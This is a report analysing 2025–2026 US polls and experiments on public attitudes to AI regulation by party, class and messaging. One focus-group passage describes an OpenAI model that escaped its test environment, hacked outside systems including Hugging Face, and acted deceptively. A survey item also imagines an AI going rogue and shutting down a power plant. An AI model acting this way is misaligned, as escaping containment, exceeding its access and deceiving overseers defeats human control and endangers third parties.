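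Because the parties are split over tech companies, a coalition that campaigns against "Big Tech" now appeals more to Democrats than to Republicans, although the populist right helped popularize that message. Some voters who have warmed to OpenAI may still support rules that bind it, so polls about rules need to be considered separately from polls about companies.

### Support for rules

Party gaps on AI regulation differ considerably depending on how pollsters word the question. The Annenberg surveys asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In October, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) asked likely voters in Georgia whether the government should do more to regulate AI or let companies regulate themselves. Fox News (2026) asked voters in May about putting the public interest first in AI policy and reported that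 large majorities of every party put it first.

The AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that favours stronger regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. According to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 68 percent supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before companies could release them widely. *Trump and AI* (2026) covers another survey of 1,007 likely voters, who were asked on September 15 and 16 whether safety or innovation was their priority. The document lists no sponsor, so its results deserve less weight until another pollster repeats them.

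| Survey | Position | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Government has done too little | 58 | 80 |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October | Government should do more | 61 | 82 |
| AI Policy Institute, in the Miami Herald, June | Review advanced models before release | 64 | 76 |
| *Trump and AI*, September | Safety before innovation | 73 | 80 |
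| Fox News, May | Public interest comes first | 77 | 83 |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans exceeds 20 points when people judge how much the government is doing, but is 12 points or less when they judge a particular safeguard or a general priority. One likely reason is that some Democrats answer "too little" partly because they dislike the Trump administration. The question about pre-release review is less affected by this because it describes a rule, although respondents may still think of the people who would run the review.

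The figures for the review also hold up after allowing for sampling error. Assuming 400 respondents per party, the institute's published margin of error of 4.2 points implies margins of about 7 points for each party and 9 for the gap between them. Republican support is therefore above half, and the 12-point gap between the parties is probably real. It is harder to say how firm the support is. The question as reported mentions no drawbacks, such as slower progress or an advantage for China, and a group that wants regulation has reason to choose favorable wording. Respondents may also have had different ideas of what a review would involve. A few days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit their models for review, and some Republicans may have thought they were endorsing his policy.

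Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reported a poll that gave Trump voters more options. Only 13 percent wanted the federal government to stay out and let the market decide. About three-quarters wanted it either to impose strict regulations or to set broad principles and let companies work out the details. That total combines two policies with very different consequences. Broad principles might satisfy many people on the tech right, but AI safety advocates want duties that a regulator can enforce.

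In the same poll, Trump voters chose between safe, well-regulated AI and the fastest possible development to beat China. Among those who did not identify as MAGA, 54 percent chose safety even if China developed AI faster. MAGA voters split 42 to 42, so neither group had a majority for speed. Comparing subgroups like these requires a large poll, because the gap between two groups of 200 people has a margin of error of about 10 points.

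In both parties, more voters also want the federal government to regulate AI than want the states to do it. Politico found that 59 percent of Trump voters wanted the federal government to set the rules and 24 percent preferred the states. Among Harris voters, the figures were 51 and 27 percent. In the Annenberg survey of February and March, where more people were unsure, 47 percent of Republicans and 57 percent of Democrats wanted the federal government to take the lead, and 15 percent of each party preferred the states. Opponents of preemption therefore cannot assume that voters share their attachment to state power, though neither poll asked about a moratorium on state laws.

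A cross-party coalition would find it harder to agree on international rules than on domestic testing, and might split over a treaty. In the May Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

The two Annenberg surveys provide the best recent evidence on whether support for regulation is changing, because 1,241 people took part in both. Between late winter and summer, the share who thought the government had done too little rose from 53 to 58 percent among Republicans and from 77 to 80 percent among Democrats. These changes could be due to chance, and they give no sign that Republicans are turning against regulation or that the parties are moving further apart. However, the surveys were only four months apart, and they cannot show whether the gap was narrower before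 Trump returned to office.

### Trust in government to make the rules

Trust in the government to regulate AI has reversed by party more sharply than any other opinion in these polls. In 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats told Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. In February 2026, Pew found that the figures were 61 percent for Republicans and 74 percent for Democrats.

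The reversal probably happened early. In March 2025, two months after Trump's inauguration, a Pew Research Center survey of 3,605 adults found that 54 percent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. These results are not directly comparable with the confidence figures because the questions were worded differently. Most Republicans expressed trust in "the U.S." in 2025, but most lacked confidence in "the U.S. government" in 2026. Republicans may have lost trust in the government's ability to regulate AI, but the change in wording could also account for much of the difference.

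Among Democrats, 54 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI, while 36 percent trusted the United States. They therefore distrust the government in power, not public regulation in general. This is a problem for a bill's sponsors, because Democrats want rules the most but may not want to give new powers to an agency whose head Trump appoints. Republicans have more confidence in that agency now but could lose it under a Democratic president. A bill that gives the testing to an independent body might suit both. Quinnipiac found 86 percent support for independent safety standards for AI companies.

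Polls conflict on the related question of which party would handle AI better, and their results depend on the answer options people are given. In the NBC poll, 24 percent saw little difference between the parties, and another third were satisfied with neither. Rothschild reported that Republicans led 42 to 40 in September's New York Times/Siena poll, ahead by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 but behind by 32 among those under 30. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had Democrats ahead 42 to 29, while 13 percent volunteered that there was no difference and 16 percent gave no opinion.

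### Whether Republicans follow Trump

Trump has embraced the AI industry, resisted calls to slow it down and called warnings about AI a "hoax". One explanation for the change in opinion is that Republican voters have adopted his view. If so, a cross-party coalition will keep Republican support only as long as he tolerates it.

Some of the evidence fits. Republican trust in government regulation rose when Trump took office. Concern about AI fell among conservative Republicans, who are likely to be among his strongest supporters, but not among moderate ones. In Politico's poll, MAGA voters also viewed his policy more favourably than his other voters did. Fifty-five percent of them thought the administration had done enough to keep the United States ahead in AI, compared with 43 percent of other Trump voters. They were also less likely to expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates.

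Each of these facts has another explanation. People tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it, whatever its policy on AI. Voters who accept the MAGA label already agree with Trump more than others do, so it is unsurprising that they like his AI policy more. Republican concern had also begun to fall by August 2024, before he won the election, although the drop was only 4 points. And if people who liked technology joined the Republicans after 2023, concern in the party would have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

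Trump's influence on Republicans also cannot explain why Democrats became more worried, which accounts for half of the reversal since 2023. Democrats may have been partly reacting against him. The shift in expectations about jobs came almost entirely from Democrats. Pew found that the share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 58 percent in 2024 to 75 percent in 2026, while the Republican share went from 70 to 68 percent.

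Republicans have mostly not followed Trump on AI rules. In the *Trump and AI* survey, 77 percent of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI policy. Seventy-three percent put safety ahead of innovation, while only 28 percent thought that Trump did. The survey's unnamed sponsor is a reason for caution, but polls with known sponsors also show that most Republicans want the government to do more about AI.

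Data centres are a stronger test, since Trump's policy is to build more of them. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's area rose from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans and from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats. The Republican change is well outside the margin of error. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) describes a September Quinnipiac poll in which 55 percent of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. Republicans can evidently move away from the president's position within a few months when a project could affect their own town. An unreleased frontier model is a more remote danger, so voters may be more willing to take a leader's word about it.

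Trump has also given his supporters mixed signals. He opposed regulation, but he asked companies to submit their models for review and in September persuaded several of them to sign a voluntary safety accord. That may be why 42 percent of Republicans in the *Trump and AI* survey were not sure what they thought of his AI policy. Since they have not rejected his position, a clear campaign by him against binding rules could still win many of them over. Surveys cannot measure how many, because they do not control what respondents have heard.

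## Opinion surveys by income, education and occupation

Working-class Americans expect less good from AI than richer and better-educated people do, but they are no more likely to support regulating it. Opinions on whether AI will improve people's own lives differ by income and education at least as much as by party, while opinions on whether the government should do more about AI differ far more by party.

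### Expected benefits

In April 2025, Quinnipiac University asked 1,562 adults whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. Sixty percent of people with household incomes above $200,000 expected more good, while 59 percent of those below $50,000 expected more harm. It asked 1,397 adults the same question in March 2026. The table gives the percentage in each group who expected more good than harm. The job types cover employed people only, and independents count as neither Republicans nor Democrats.

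| Group | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Income below $50,000 | 26 | 26 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 36 | 38 |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 49 | 37 |
| Above $200,000 | 60 | 52 |
| No four-year degree | 32 | 31 |
| Four-year degree | 48 | 40 |
| Blue-collar job | 29 | 32 |
| White-collar job | 52 | 43 |
| Republicans | 36 | 39 |
| Democrats | 35 | 32 |

In 2025 the parties were one point apart in optimism, while graduates were 16 points more optimistic than people without degrees. In 2026 the party gap was 7 points and the education gap 9. The income gap was still 26 points, but that figure compares only the highest and lowest income groups. Party and education both divide the public into large groups, so their gaps are more comparable, and these were about the same size in 2026.

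Some of the narrowing between classes may be chance. If a tenth of each sample had incomes above $200,000, the 8-point fall in the income gap is well within its margin of error of about 15 points. The 12-point fall in optimism among people earning $100,000 to $200,000 is harder to attribute to chance. Optimism in the poorest group did not change, so the classes moved closer together because better-off people became less optimistic.

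*Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 54 percent of voters with household incomes of at least $100,000 viewed AI favourably in the Fox News poll of April 2026, compared with 43 percent of all voters. If those higher-income voters made up 35 to 40 percent of the sample, about 36 percent of everyone else viewed AI favourably, an income gap of roughly 17 points. The party gap was similar. Fifty-three percent of Republicans viewed AI favourably, and no more than 39 percent of Democrats can have done so, since 61 percent viewed it unfavourably, which makes the gap at least 14 points. Women without a degree were among the most negative groups, with 60 percent unfavourable. These comparisons are rough because Fox News (2026) reports results for groups as small as 100 people, which have a margin of error of about 10 points.

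Navigator Research, a polling project that advises progressive groups, found the same pattern in December 2025 among 1,000 registered voters from an online panel. Graduates, white-collar workers and people in households above $100,000 viewed AI more favourably than other voters did (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025, *Views of AI and data centers*). AI's net favourability was +17 among Republicans and +2 among Democrats.

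### Concern and support for rules

People without degrees are less hopeful about AI than people with degrees, but not more worried. The next table gives percentages by party and class for four questions from Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll.

| Answer | Republicans | Democrats | No degree | Degree | Below $50,000 | Above $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More good than harm in daily life | 39 | 32 | 31 | 40 | 26 | 52 |
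| Very concerned about AI | 28 | 49 | 38 | 39 | 40 | 31 |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | 61 | 78 | 68 | 73 | 72 | 63 |
| Government does too little to regulate AI | 59 | 88 | 71 | 80 | 74 | 75 |

The share of people who were very concerned differed by 21 points between the parties, but by only one point between people with and without degrees. On regulation, the party gap was 29 points and the education gap was 9, with graduates more likely to want the government to do more. This is probably partly because graduates are more likely to be Democrats. The richest and poorest groups gave almost identical answers.

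About seven in ten people without degrees think the government does too little, so a coalition could win working-class support for AI rules. But it cannot rely on class to overcome party differences. On this evidence, a Republican legislator whose district has many voters without degrees will not face more demand for regulation than one whose district has many graduates. Navigator found a smaller gap between the parties, perhaps because it did not ask people to judge the government's record. In its survey, 63 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation to limit AI's potential harm.

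### Expectations about jobs

The classes' views on jobs also differ mainly in how many people expect to gain. In June 2026 Ipsos interviewed 1,533 adults in the labour force for Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal group, and asked them to choose between two descriptions of AI in American workplaces. In Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), 30 percent said AI would free up workers' time and help them with harder tasks, and 67 percent said it would eliminate jobs and put more pressure on workers. The answers were consistent across income and education, according to Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026).

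Answers about people's own jobs varied much more. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that 46 percent of graduates and about 40 percent of workers earning over $100,000 expected AI to improve their job, compared with 19 percent of those with a high school education. Semafor gives the same 19 percent for workers earning under $50,000. Both figures may be right, since the low-income and high-school-educated groups overlap.

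Low-paid workers were only a little more fearful than others. Ten percent of those earning under $50,000 thought AI would replace their job, compared with 5 percent of high earners. A little over a fifth of low-paid workers thought AI would make their job harder or less fulfilling, close to the 24 percent of all employed respondents who did. If Semafor's 19 percent is correct, nearly half of low-paid workers must have expected AI to have no effect on their job or skipped the question, compared with 36 percent of all employed respondents.

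Alex Jacquez of Groundwork told Semafor that the results were "yet another class divide for the American public". That description fits what people expect for themselves but not their views of the economy, which are pessimistic across classes. Groundwork did not publish results by party, so the poll does not show whether class or party matters more.

Other surveys also suggest that people of different classes share a fear of job loss. In June 2026, 53 percent of Americans feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, and Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) describes that worry as fairly even across education levels. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) covers a poll of workers making under $50,000, in which 52 percent were fearful or unclear about what AI could mean for their jobs.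 That figure combines two different answers and comes without a comparison to better-paid workers, so it is weak evidence about class differences.

### Why the most exposed workers are less negative

White-collar workers have more reason than blue-collar workers to feel threatened by AI. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 49 percent of white-collar workers used AI to help with their job, compared with 18 percent of blue-collar workers. White-collar occupations are also more exposed, meaning that AI could do or speed up more of their tasks. AEI's *Who benefits from AI* cites an Anthropic analysis in which workers in the most exposed occupations earned 47 percent more on average than those in the least exposed. Thirty-two percent of white-collar workers were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, compared with 22 percent of blue-collar workers. Yet blue-collar workers were more likely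 to expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, by 59 to 50 percent.

Economists would first ask whether AI complements a worker, by making their labour more valuable, or substitutes for them, by doing the work instead. Equitable Growth's *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers* similarly distinguishes uses of AI that assist people from those that displace them. Groundwork's results support the idea that graduates see AI as a complement, since they were more than twice as likely as workers with a high school education to expect a better job from it.

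Fear of being replaced by AI does not explain manual workers' negative views well, because they worry less about their own jobs than office workers do. A more plausible explanation is that office workers see both a risk and a benefit in AI, while manual workers see little benefit. Experts also offer workers little guidance about who will lose out. The 2026 preprint *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* examines models that predict which occupations are vulnerable and finds that their forecasts differ widely.

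AI could help less skilled people most, and it did in some of the experiments reviewed in *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis 2026). In one, access to ChatGPT cut the time that professionals needed for writing tasks by roughly 40 percent, and the weakest performers gained the most. But the participants all had office jobs, so the result has little relevance to roofers or cleaners. Respondents in *On-the-Job Exposure to AI Among Lower-Income Workers* (Kneebone and Holmes 2025) saw ways that AI could benefit lower-income workers, but feared that without safeguards it would leave vulnerable people worse off.

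Another explanation is that workers do not trust employers to share the gains from AI. In the Groundwork survey, 51 percent said that AI at work would benefit only or mostly owners and executives, and 6 percent said it would benefit only or mostly workers. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that 27 percent of adults trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Such widespread distrust helps to explain why people in general view AI negatively, but it would explain a class gap only if working-class people were more distrustful. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, people without degrees were slightly less distrustful than graduates. Seventy-four percent of them said businesses were not open enough about their use of AI, compared with 81 percent of graduates, and 43 percent said the people leading AI development did not represent their interests, compared with 54 percent of graduates.

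People may also dislike AI because they have little experience with it. In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, 74 percent of those who used AI tools very often expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 20 percent of those who never used them. Forty-two percent of people with incomes below $50,000 never used the tools, compared with 14 percent of those with incomes above $200,000.

Differences in how often people use AI could account for about half of the income gap in optimism, according to a rough calculation from Quinnipiac's tables. The calculation assumes that opinions depend only on frequency of use, and applies the average opinion of very frequent, occasional, rare and non-users to each income group. On that basis, 34 percent of the poorest group and 50 percent of the richest would be optimistic, a gap of 16 points compared with the actual gap of 34 points. The same calculation for education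 gives a gap of only 3 points, compared with an actual 16, because people with and without degrees used AI tools at fairly similar rates overall. The difference in use was larger at work, where 38 percent of employed graduates and 19 percent of other employed people used them at least sometimes.

Even these figures probably exaggerate the effect of experience, because people who like AI are more willing to use it. Public opinion of AI has also worsened as use has grown. Quinnipiac found that the share of people using AI for research rose from 37 to 51 percent in a year, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose from 44 to 55 percent. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that people feel more knowledgeable about AI than in 2024, but also more negative.

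Of these explanations, the expected benefit at work best fits the education gap, while experience may account for a good part of the income gap. None of the polls measured all of them together, so how much each contributes is a guess. If workers are negative because they gain nothing from AI, a campaign could win them over with a law that gives them a share of the gains, but the law could also soften their opposition to the industry. AI safety advocates would then have allies whose demands a company could meet without making its models safer.

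### Why Democrats use AI more at work

Education and occupation also account for an apparent political difference in AI use at work. Bloom and Makridis studied 34,749 responses from 17,369 people in 2024 and 2025, taken from the Gallup Workforce Panel, which repeatedly surveys the same American workers. They counted people as frequent users if they used AI at work at least a few times a week. They assigned independents to the party those people had last identified with and left out anyone who had always reported being independent.

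In the last quarter of 2025, 27.8 percent of Democrats and 22.5 percent of Republicans were frequent users of AI. Democrats also used it for a wider range of activities and worked in occupations slightly more exposed to it. Bloom and Makridis show that the gap in use arises largely because the two parties contain different mixes of people, rather than because Republicans are more suspicious of the technology. Such a composition effect can occur even if similar people in each party behave alike.

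To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each party has 1,000 workers and, in both parties, 40 percent of graduates and 10 percent of non-graduates use AI frequently.

| Invented numbers | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 600 | 300 |
| Frequent users among graduates | 240 | 120 |
| Non-graduates | 400 | 700 |
| Frequent users among non-graduates | 40 | 70 |
| Frequent users in total | 280 (28%) | 190 (19%) |

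Democrats lead by 9 points, although party has no effect on anyone's use. The mix of graduates and non-graduates can even hide a difference in the other direction. If only 38 percent of Democratic graduates and 8 percent of Democratic non-graduates used AI frequently, the Democratic total would be 26 percent. Democrats would still lead by 7 points overall while trailing Republicans by 2 points at each level of education.

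Bloom and Makridis use regression to make such comparisons with many characteristics at once. Their model, slightly simplified, is

y = α + β × Democrat + γ × X + ε

Here y is 1 for frequent users and 0 for everyone else, and "Democrat" is 1 for Democrats and 0 for Republicans. X is the other characteristics, α is a constant, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The number of interest is β, the difference in frequent use between Democrats and Republicans who are alike in X. It changes as the researchers add characteristics to X.

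| Held constant, besides the date of the survey | Democrats' lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 4.8 |
| Age, sex, race, marriage and children | 4.1 |
| Education | 0.8 |
| Occupation | 1.6 |
| Industry | 2.3 |
| All of these | −2.1 |

Education alone explains 4.0 points of the 4.8-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in frequent AI use. Fifty-seven percent of the Democrats and 30 percent of the Republicans had a degree. Graduates were 16.2 points more likely to be frequent users than people with no college education, so the 27-point difference in graduates produces a gap of 0.27 × 16.2, or about 4.4 points. A larger share of Republicans had attended college without completing a four-year degree, which narrows the gap by 0.4 points. The remaining 0.8 points could be chance. Once the model also includes personal characteristics, occupation and industry, Democrats are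 slightly less likely than comparable Republicans to use AI frequently.

The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Because it measures what people do with AI, it cannot show that party differences in opinion have the same cause. It does cover one opinion that may not fit the same pattern, which is whether people expect technology to eliminate their job within five years. Through 2025, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to expect this. In a revised version with data from early 2026, Bloom and Makridis report a gap of 4.2 points that differences in education and jobs do not explain. Quinnipiac found hardly any party gap in March, when 26 percent of employed Republicans and 24 percent of employed Democrats were concerned that AI would make their job obsolete. However, its samples were much smaller, and being concerned about losing a job is not the same as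 thinking it likely.

Differences in education can also hide part of the gap between the parties. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, Republicans were 7 points more likely than Democrats to expect AI to do good in daily life, even though graduates were more optimistic than other people and fewer Republicans have degrees. If the parties in that poll differed in education as much as those in the Gallup panel, education alone would have put Democrats ahead by about 2 points. The gap between Republicans and Democrats with the same education is therefore probably 9 or 10 points. Organisers may find that Republican electricians are less pessimistic about AI than Democratic electricians.

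### Union households, rural voters and class within parties

Evidence on union households is thin. In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, 51 percent of employed people in union households expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 41 percent of other employed people. Those in union households were also more likely to think their employer used AI to monitor them (29 percent to 19 percent), but no more likely to worry that AI would make their job obsolete. If they made up a sixth of the 867 employed respondents, these 10-point gaps only just exceed their margins of error. The union-household category also includes people who are not union members, and it combines teachers with building workers, whose unions want different things from AI. Quinnipiac's 2026 tables do not include the daily-life comparison.

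Rural voters are important to any coalition with conservatives, but Quinnipiac, Ipsos and Groundwork did not report their opinions separately. Ipsos did weight its sample to match the shares of people living inside and outside metropolitan areas. *AI labor politics* shows that counties with more liberals have more AI jobs, but where employers hire does not show what people in other counties think.

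The most serious gap is the lack of results by class within each party. In 2025, Quinnipiac found that 45 percent of employed Republicans described their job as blue-collar, compared with 22 percent of employed Democrats. Blue-collar workers are more pessimistic about AI than white-collar workers, but Republicans are more optimistic than Democrats. Quinnipiac, Groundwork and Navigator have not published separate results for blue-collar Republicans, the voters whom MAGA populists claim to represent.

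Ordinary polls are too small to measure class differences among Republicans well. A survey of 1,000 people might include 270 Republicans without degrees and 130 with them, and the difference between those two groups would have a margin of error of more than 10 points. With 5,000 respondents, about as many as Pew Research Center interviewed in February 2026, the margin would fall to about 5 points, enough to detect a class gap as large as the one Quinnipiac found in the whole public.

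## Experiments on messages, candidates and party cues

Polls cannot establish whether Trump caused the fall in concern about AI among conservative Republicans, because pollsters do not control what people have heard from him. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random who hears what. Suppose they tell a random half of a sample of 1,000 Republicans that Trump opposes a testing rule, and tell the other half nothing about him. The two halves are otherwise alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If 50 percent of those told and 60 percent of the rest support the rule, hearing Trump's position lowered support by an estimated 10 points, with a margin of error of about 6.

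The experiment estimates only the effect of what the researchers assigned. If the statement affects voters without degrees more than graduates, education may not be the reason for the difference, because the researchers did not assign it. Respondents also tend to answer within minutes of reading a short text, without hearing the other side, so the effect in a survey may fade and may be larger than a campaign could achieve.

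### Candidates who take a position on AI

The Institute for Family Studies tested whether a candidate's position on AI affects voters' support. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) report on almost 6,200 respondents from a national sample and larger samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. They class Michigan as competitive and the other five states as Republican. The fieldwork took place in December 2025, according to Toscano and Bailey's *Utah Poll Voters in the Beehive State Want AI Safeguards*.

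Nationally, 36 percent of voters called AI a big threat and 35 percent found it concerning, while 21 percent found it intriguing and 8 percent exciting. About 80 percent wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, 76 percent wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI, and 62 percent thought states should be free to regulate AI. Toscano and Stone grouped voters by their 2024 presidential vote and nonvoters by whether they were conservative or liberal, and found strong support for regulating AI in both political groups.

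The survey also covered when a company should face major fines. Seventy percent of voters wanted them if an AI system convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70 percent if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69 percent if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. Support fell to 58 percent for a serious error in a legal case and 43 percent for wrong study help. Support in the Republican states was generally at or above the national average, especially in the suicide, terrorist and power plant cases. These results are encouraging for AI safety advocates because voters were about as willing to punish a company for a catastrophe as for a teenager's death. But the fines would come after the harm, and voters might be less willing to restrict a model that has not yet hurt anyone.

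In the survey, 27 percent of voters were fairly or very worried that AI would take their job within two years, but only about one in five graduates were. Quinnipiac's poll instead found that white-collar workers were more concerned than blue-collar workers about becoming obsolete. The results may conflict because the survey asked about a two-year period and measured class by education rather than occupation, so neither settles which workers feel more threatened.

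Toscano and Stone asked people to imagine learning that the Democratic or Republican candidate in their district supported one of three policies: liability for AI companies that harm children, limits on state AI laws, or faster permits for power plants that supply AI data centres. Each respondent received one randomly chosen combination of party and policy and said whether it would make them more or less likely to support the candidate. The result for each policy is the percentage who answered "more likely" minus the percentage who answered "less likely".

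| Candidate's position | Trump-aligned voters nationally | Trump-aligned voters in red states | Harris-aligned voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm to children | Favourable | Favourable | Favourable |
| Limits on state AI laws | Roughly neutral | Very unfavourable to Republican candidates | Unfavourable |
| Faster permits for data-centre power | Roughly neutral | At most slightly unfavourable | Unfavourable |

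In red states, defined here as the 17 where Trump won his largest vote shares in 2024, his supporters disliked Republican candidates who favoured preemption, while Republicans in the most Democratic states preferred such candidates. Preemption is therefore more awkward for Republican politicians in safe seats, who have most to fear from a primary challenger, than the national figures indicate. Supporting liability for harm to children was the only position that helped candidates of both parties throughout the country.

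These answers do not translate directly into votes. A Trump supporter who would have voted Republican anyway can truthfully answer "more likely" without changing their vote, and people are poor judges of what would change their vote. Toscano and Stone advise taking the reported shifts "with a grain of salt". The candidates had no opponents and no positions on abortion, taxes or immigration. Every candidate also had a position on AI, so there is no comparison with a candidate who ignored the subject. The random assignment mainly supports comparisons between the three positions, such as the finding that liability was more popular than preemption.

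The findings for single states are less certain than the national ones. Suppose a state sample contained 800 voters, 500 of them aligned with Trump. Only about 170 of those 500 would have been given the position on preemption, and the margin of error for their net score would be around 11 points. The especially strong opposition reported in Michigan and Louisiana could therefore be partly due to chance.

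The institute also had a stake in the result, because it had campaigned against preemption before it ran the survey. Toscano and Stone say they worded the questions neutrally, and they mention respondents who accused them of favouring the industry, but complaints from a few people are weak evidence of balance. Some of their conclusions go further than their data. They write that no pro-AI position wins votes for politicians, although they also found that Republicans in blue states favoured Republican candidates who support preemption. The institute's summary, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, predicts that these voters will oppose such candidates "at the ballot box", which no survey question can establish.

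In a YouGov poll from November 2025, 57 percent of Americans opposed adding preemption to a defence bill and 19 percent supported it, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025). A month later, Republicans nationally were about neutral towards candidates who favoured preemption. The samples and wording differ, but the contrast suggests that many people who dislike the policy would not change their vote over it.

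### Quotations without their speakers

The same survey asked people whether they agreed with five public statements about AI, without naming who made them. Respondents saw the statements in random order.

| Speaker | Argument | Agree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must exercise moral judgement and respect life | 60 |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and serves a rich elite | 44 |
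| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will improve life by speeding up science | 38 |
| David Sacks | America must cut red tape so that its AI companies win | 35 |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32 |

Eighteen percent disagreed with Altman, 21 percent with Sacks and 31 percent with Andreessen, which gives them net agreement of 20, 14 and 1 points. Pope Leo and Hawley did better still. But the pope calls for moral care and names no policy, so few people have a reason to disagree with him. Hawley makes an accusation, so it is more impressive that 44 percent of voters agreed with him. A coalition of unions and conservatives could use his argument about working people without first persuading anyone that AI poses a catastrophic risk.

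Removing the names was a sensible way to compare the arguments, but a coalition also needs to know how people react when they know who is speaking. Many Democrats might reject Hawley's words if they knew he was a Republican senator. Leo's name might help with Catholics and make less difference to evangelical Protestants. The test also measured agreement only once, so people may have already agreed with the statements before reading them.

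### Jobs, children and extinction

On messaging, AI safety advocates disagree most sharply about whether to talk about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The lead researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to raise public concern about AI, so they had no obvious reason to play down the danger.

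Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. A parent can easily imagine a chatbot encouraging a teenager's suicide, but an AI takeover seems like something from a film. They also note that online searches for AI regulation were close to zero until stories about such suicides became prominent in August 2025. The three explanations draw on research into other subjects, and a ranking of messages cannot show which of them is right, or whether people simply think extinction is unlikely.

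A British trial produced a similar ranking. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults in Britain to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Extinction mobilised people least, scoring 14 out of 100. Because two tests gave the same result, a single badly written message is less likely to explain it. The trial is a poor guide to differences between Republicans and Democrats, though, because it did not test American voters.

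Later focus groups suggest that arguments about catastrophic risk can persuade American conservatives if a speaker leads up to them with something real. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August 2026 with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants in a dial test turn a dial to show how they feel about each passage as they hear it. The first script began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

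For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its isolated test environment, hacked outside systems, including those of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Future dangers that earlier groups had dismissed as scaremongering seemed plausible to them. This fits the Seismic Foundation's argument that people respond to vivid cases. It also suggests that extinction may have scored low in earlier tests partly because they took place before incidents like this one.

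Nobody randomly assigned participants to the two rounds, so the comparison between them is not an experiment. The second script also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it dehumanises them, and added an admission that the risks sound like science fiction. Either change could have helped. The finding that conservatives disregarded warnings from the industry's own leaders is still useful, because AI safety advocates often quote those warnings as their best evidence.

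The groups agreed more on policy than on danger. In the first round, participants supported six specific measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a switch to turn a model off in a crisis. Conservatives accepted such measures more readily than "more regulation" in general, which they associated with bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey or that the government would enforce the rules competently. Campaigners may therefore do better to describe what a regulator would do than to try to convince everyone of the same danger first.

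### Scientists, journalists and the environment

An argument about electricity can also change opinions of AI, though it affects beliefs much more than it affects support for rules. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read one of four texts or none. Two texts explained how AI could save energy in buildings, and two warned that it could use as much electricity as a country such as Ireland. In each pair, one text attributed its claims to a scientist or scientific study and the other to a news article.

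On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative texts lowered people's belief that AI would help the environment by 29 points, and the positive texts raised it by 21. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed far less. Without any text, it averaged 42 on a similar scale, and the negative texts raised it by about 5 points. The evidence for that rise is modest. Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction, and found a 0.027 probability that chance alone would produce a rise this large. The more common two-sided test would give about 0.054, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Support fell by 4 points after the positive texts, which could also be chance.

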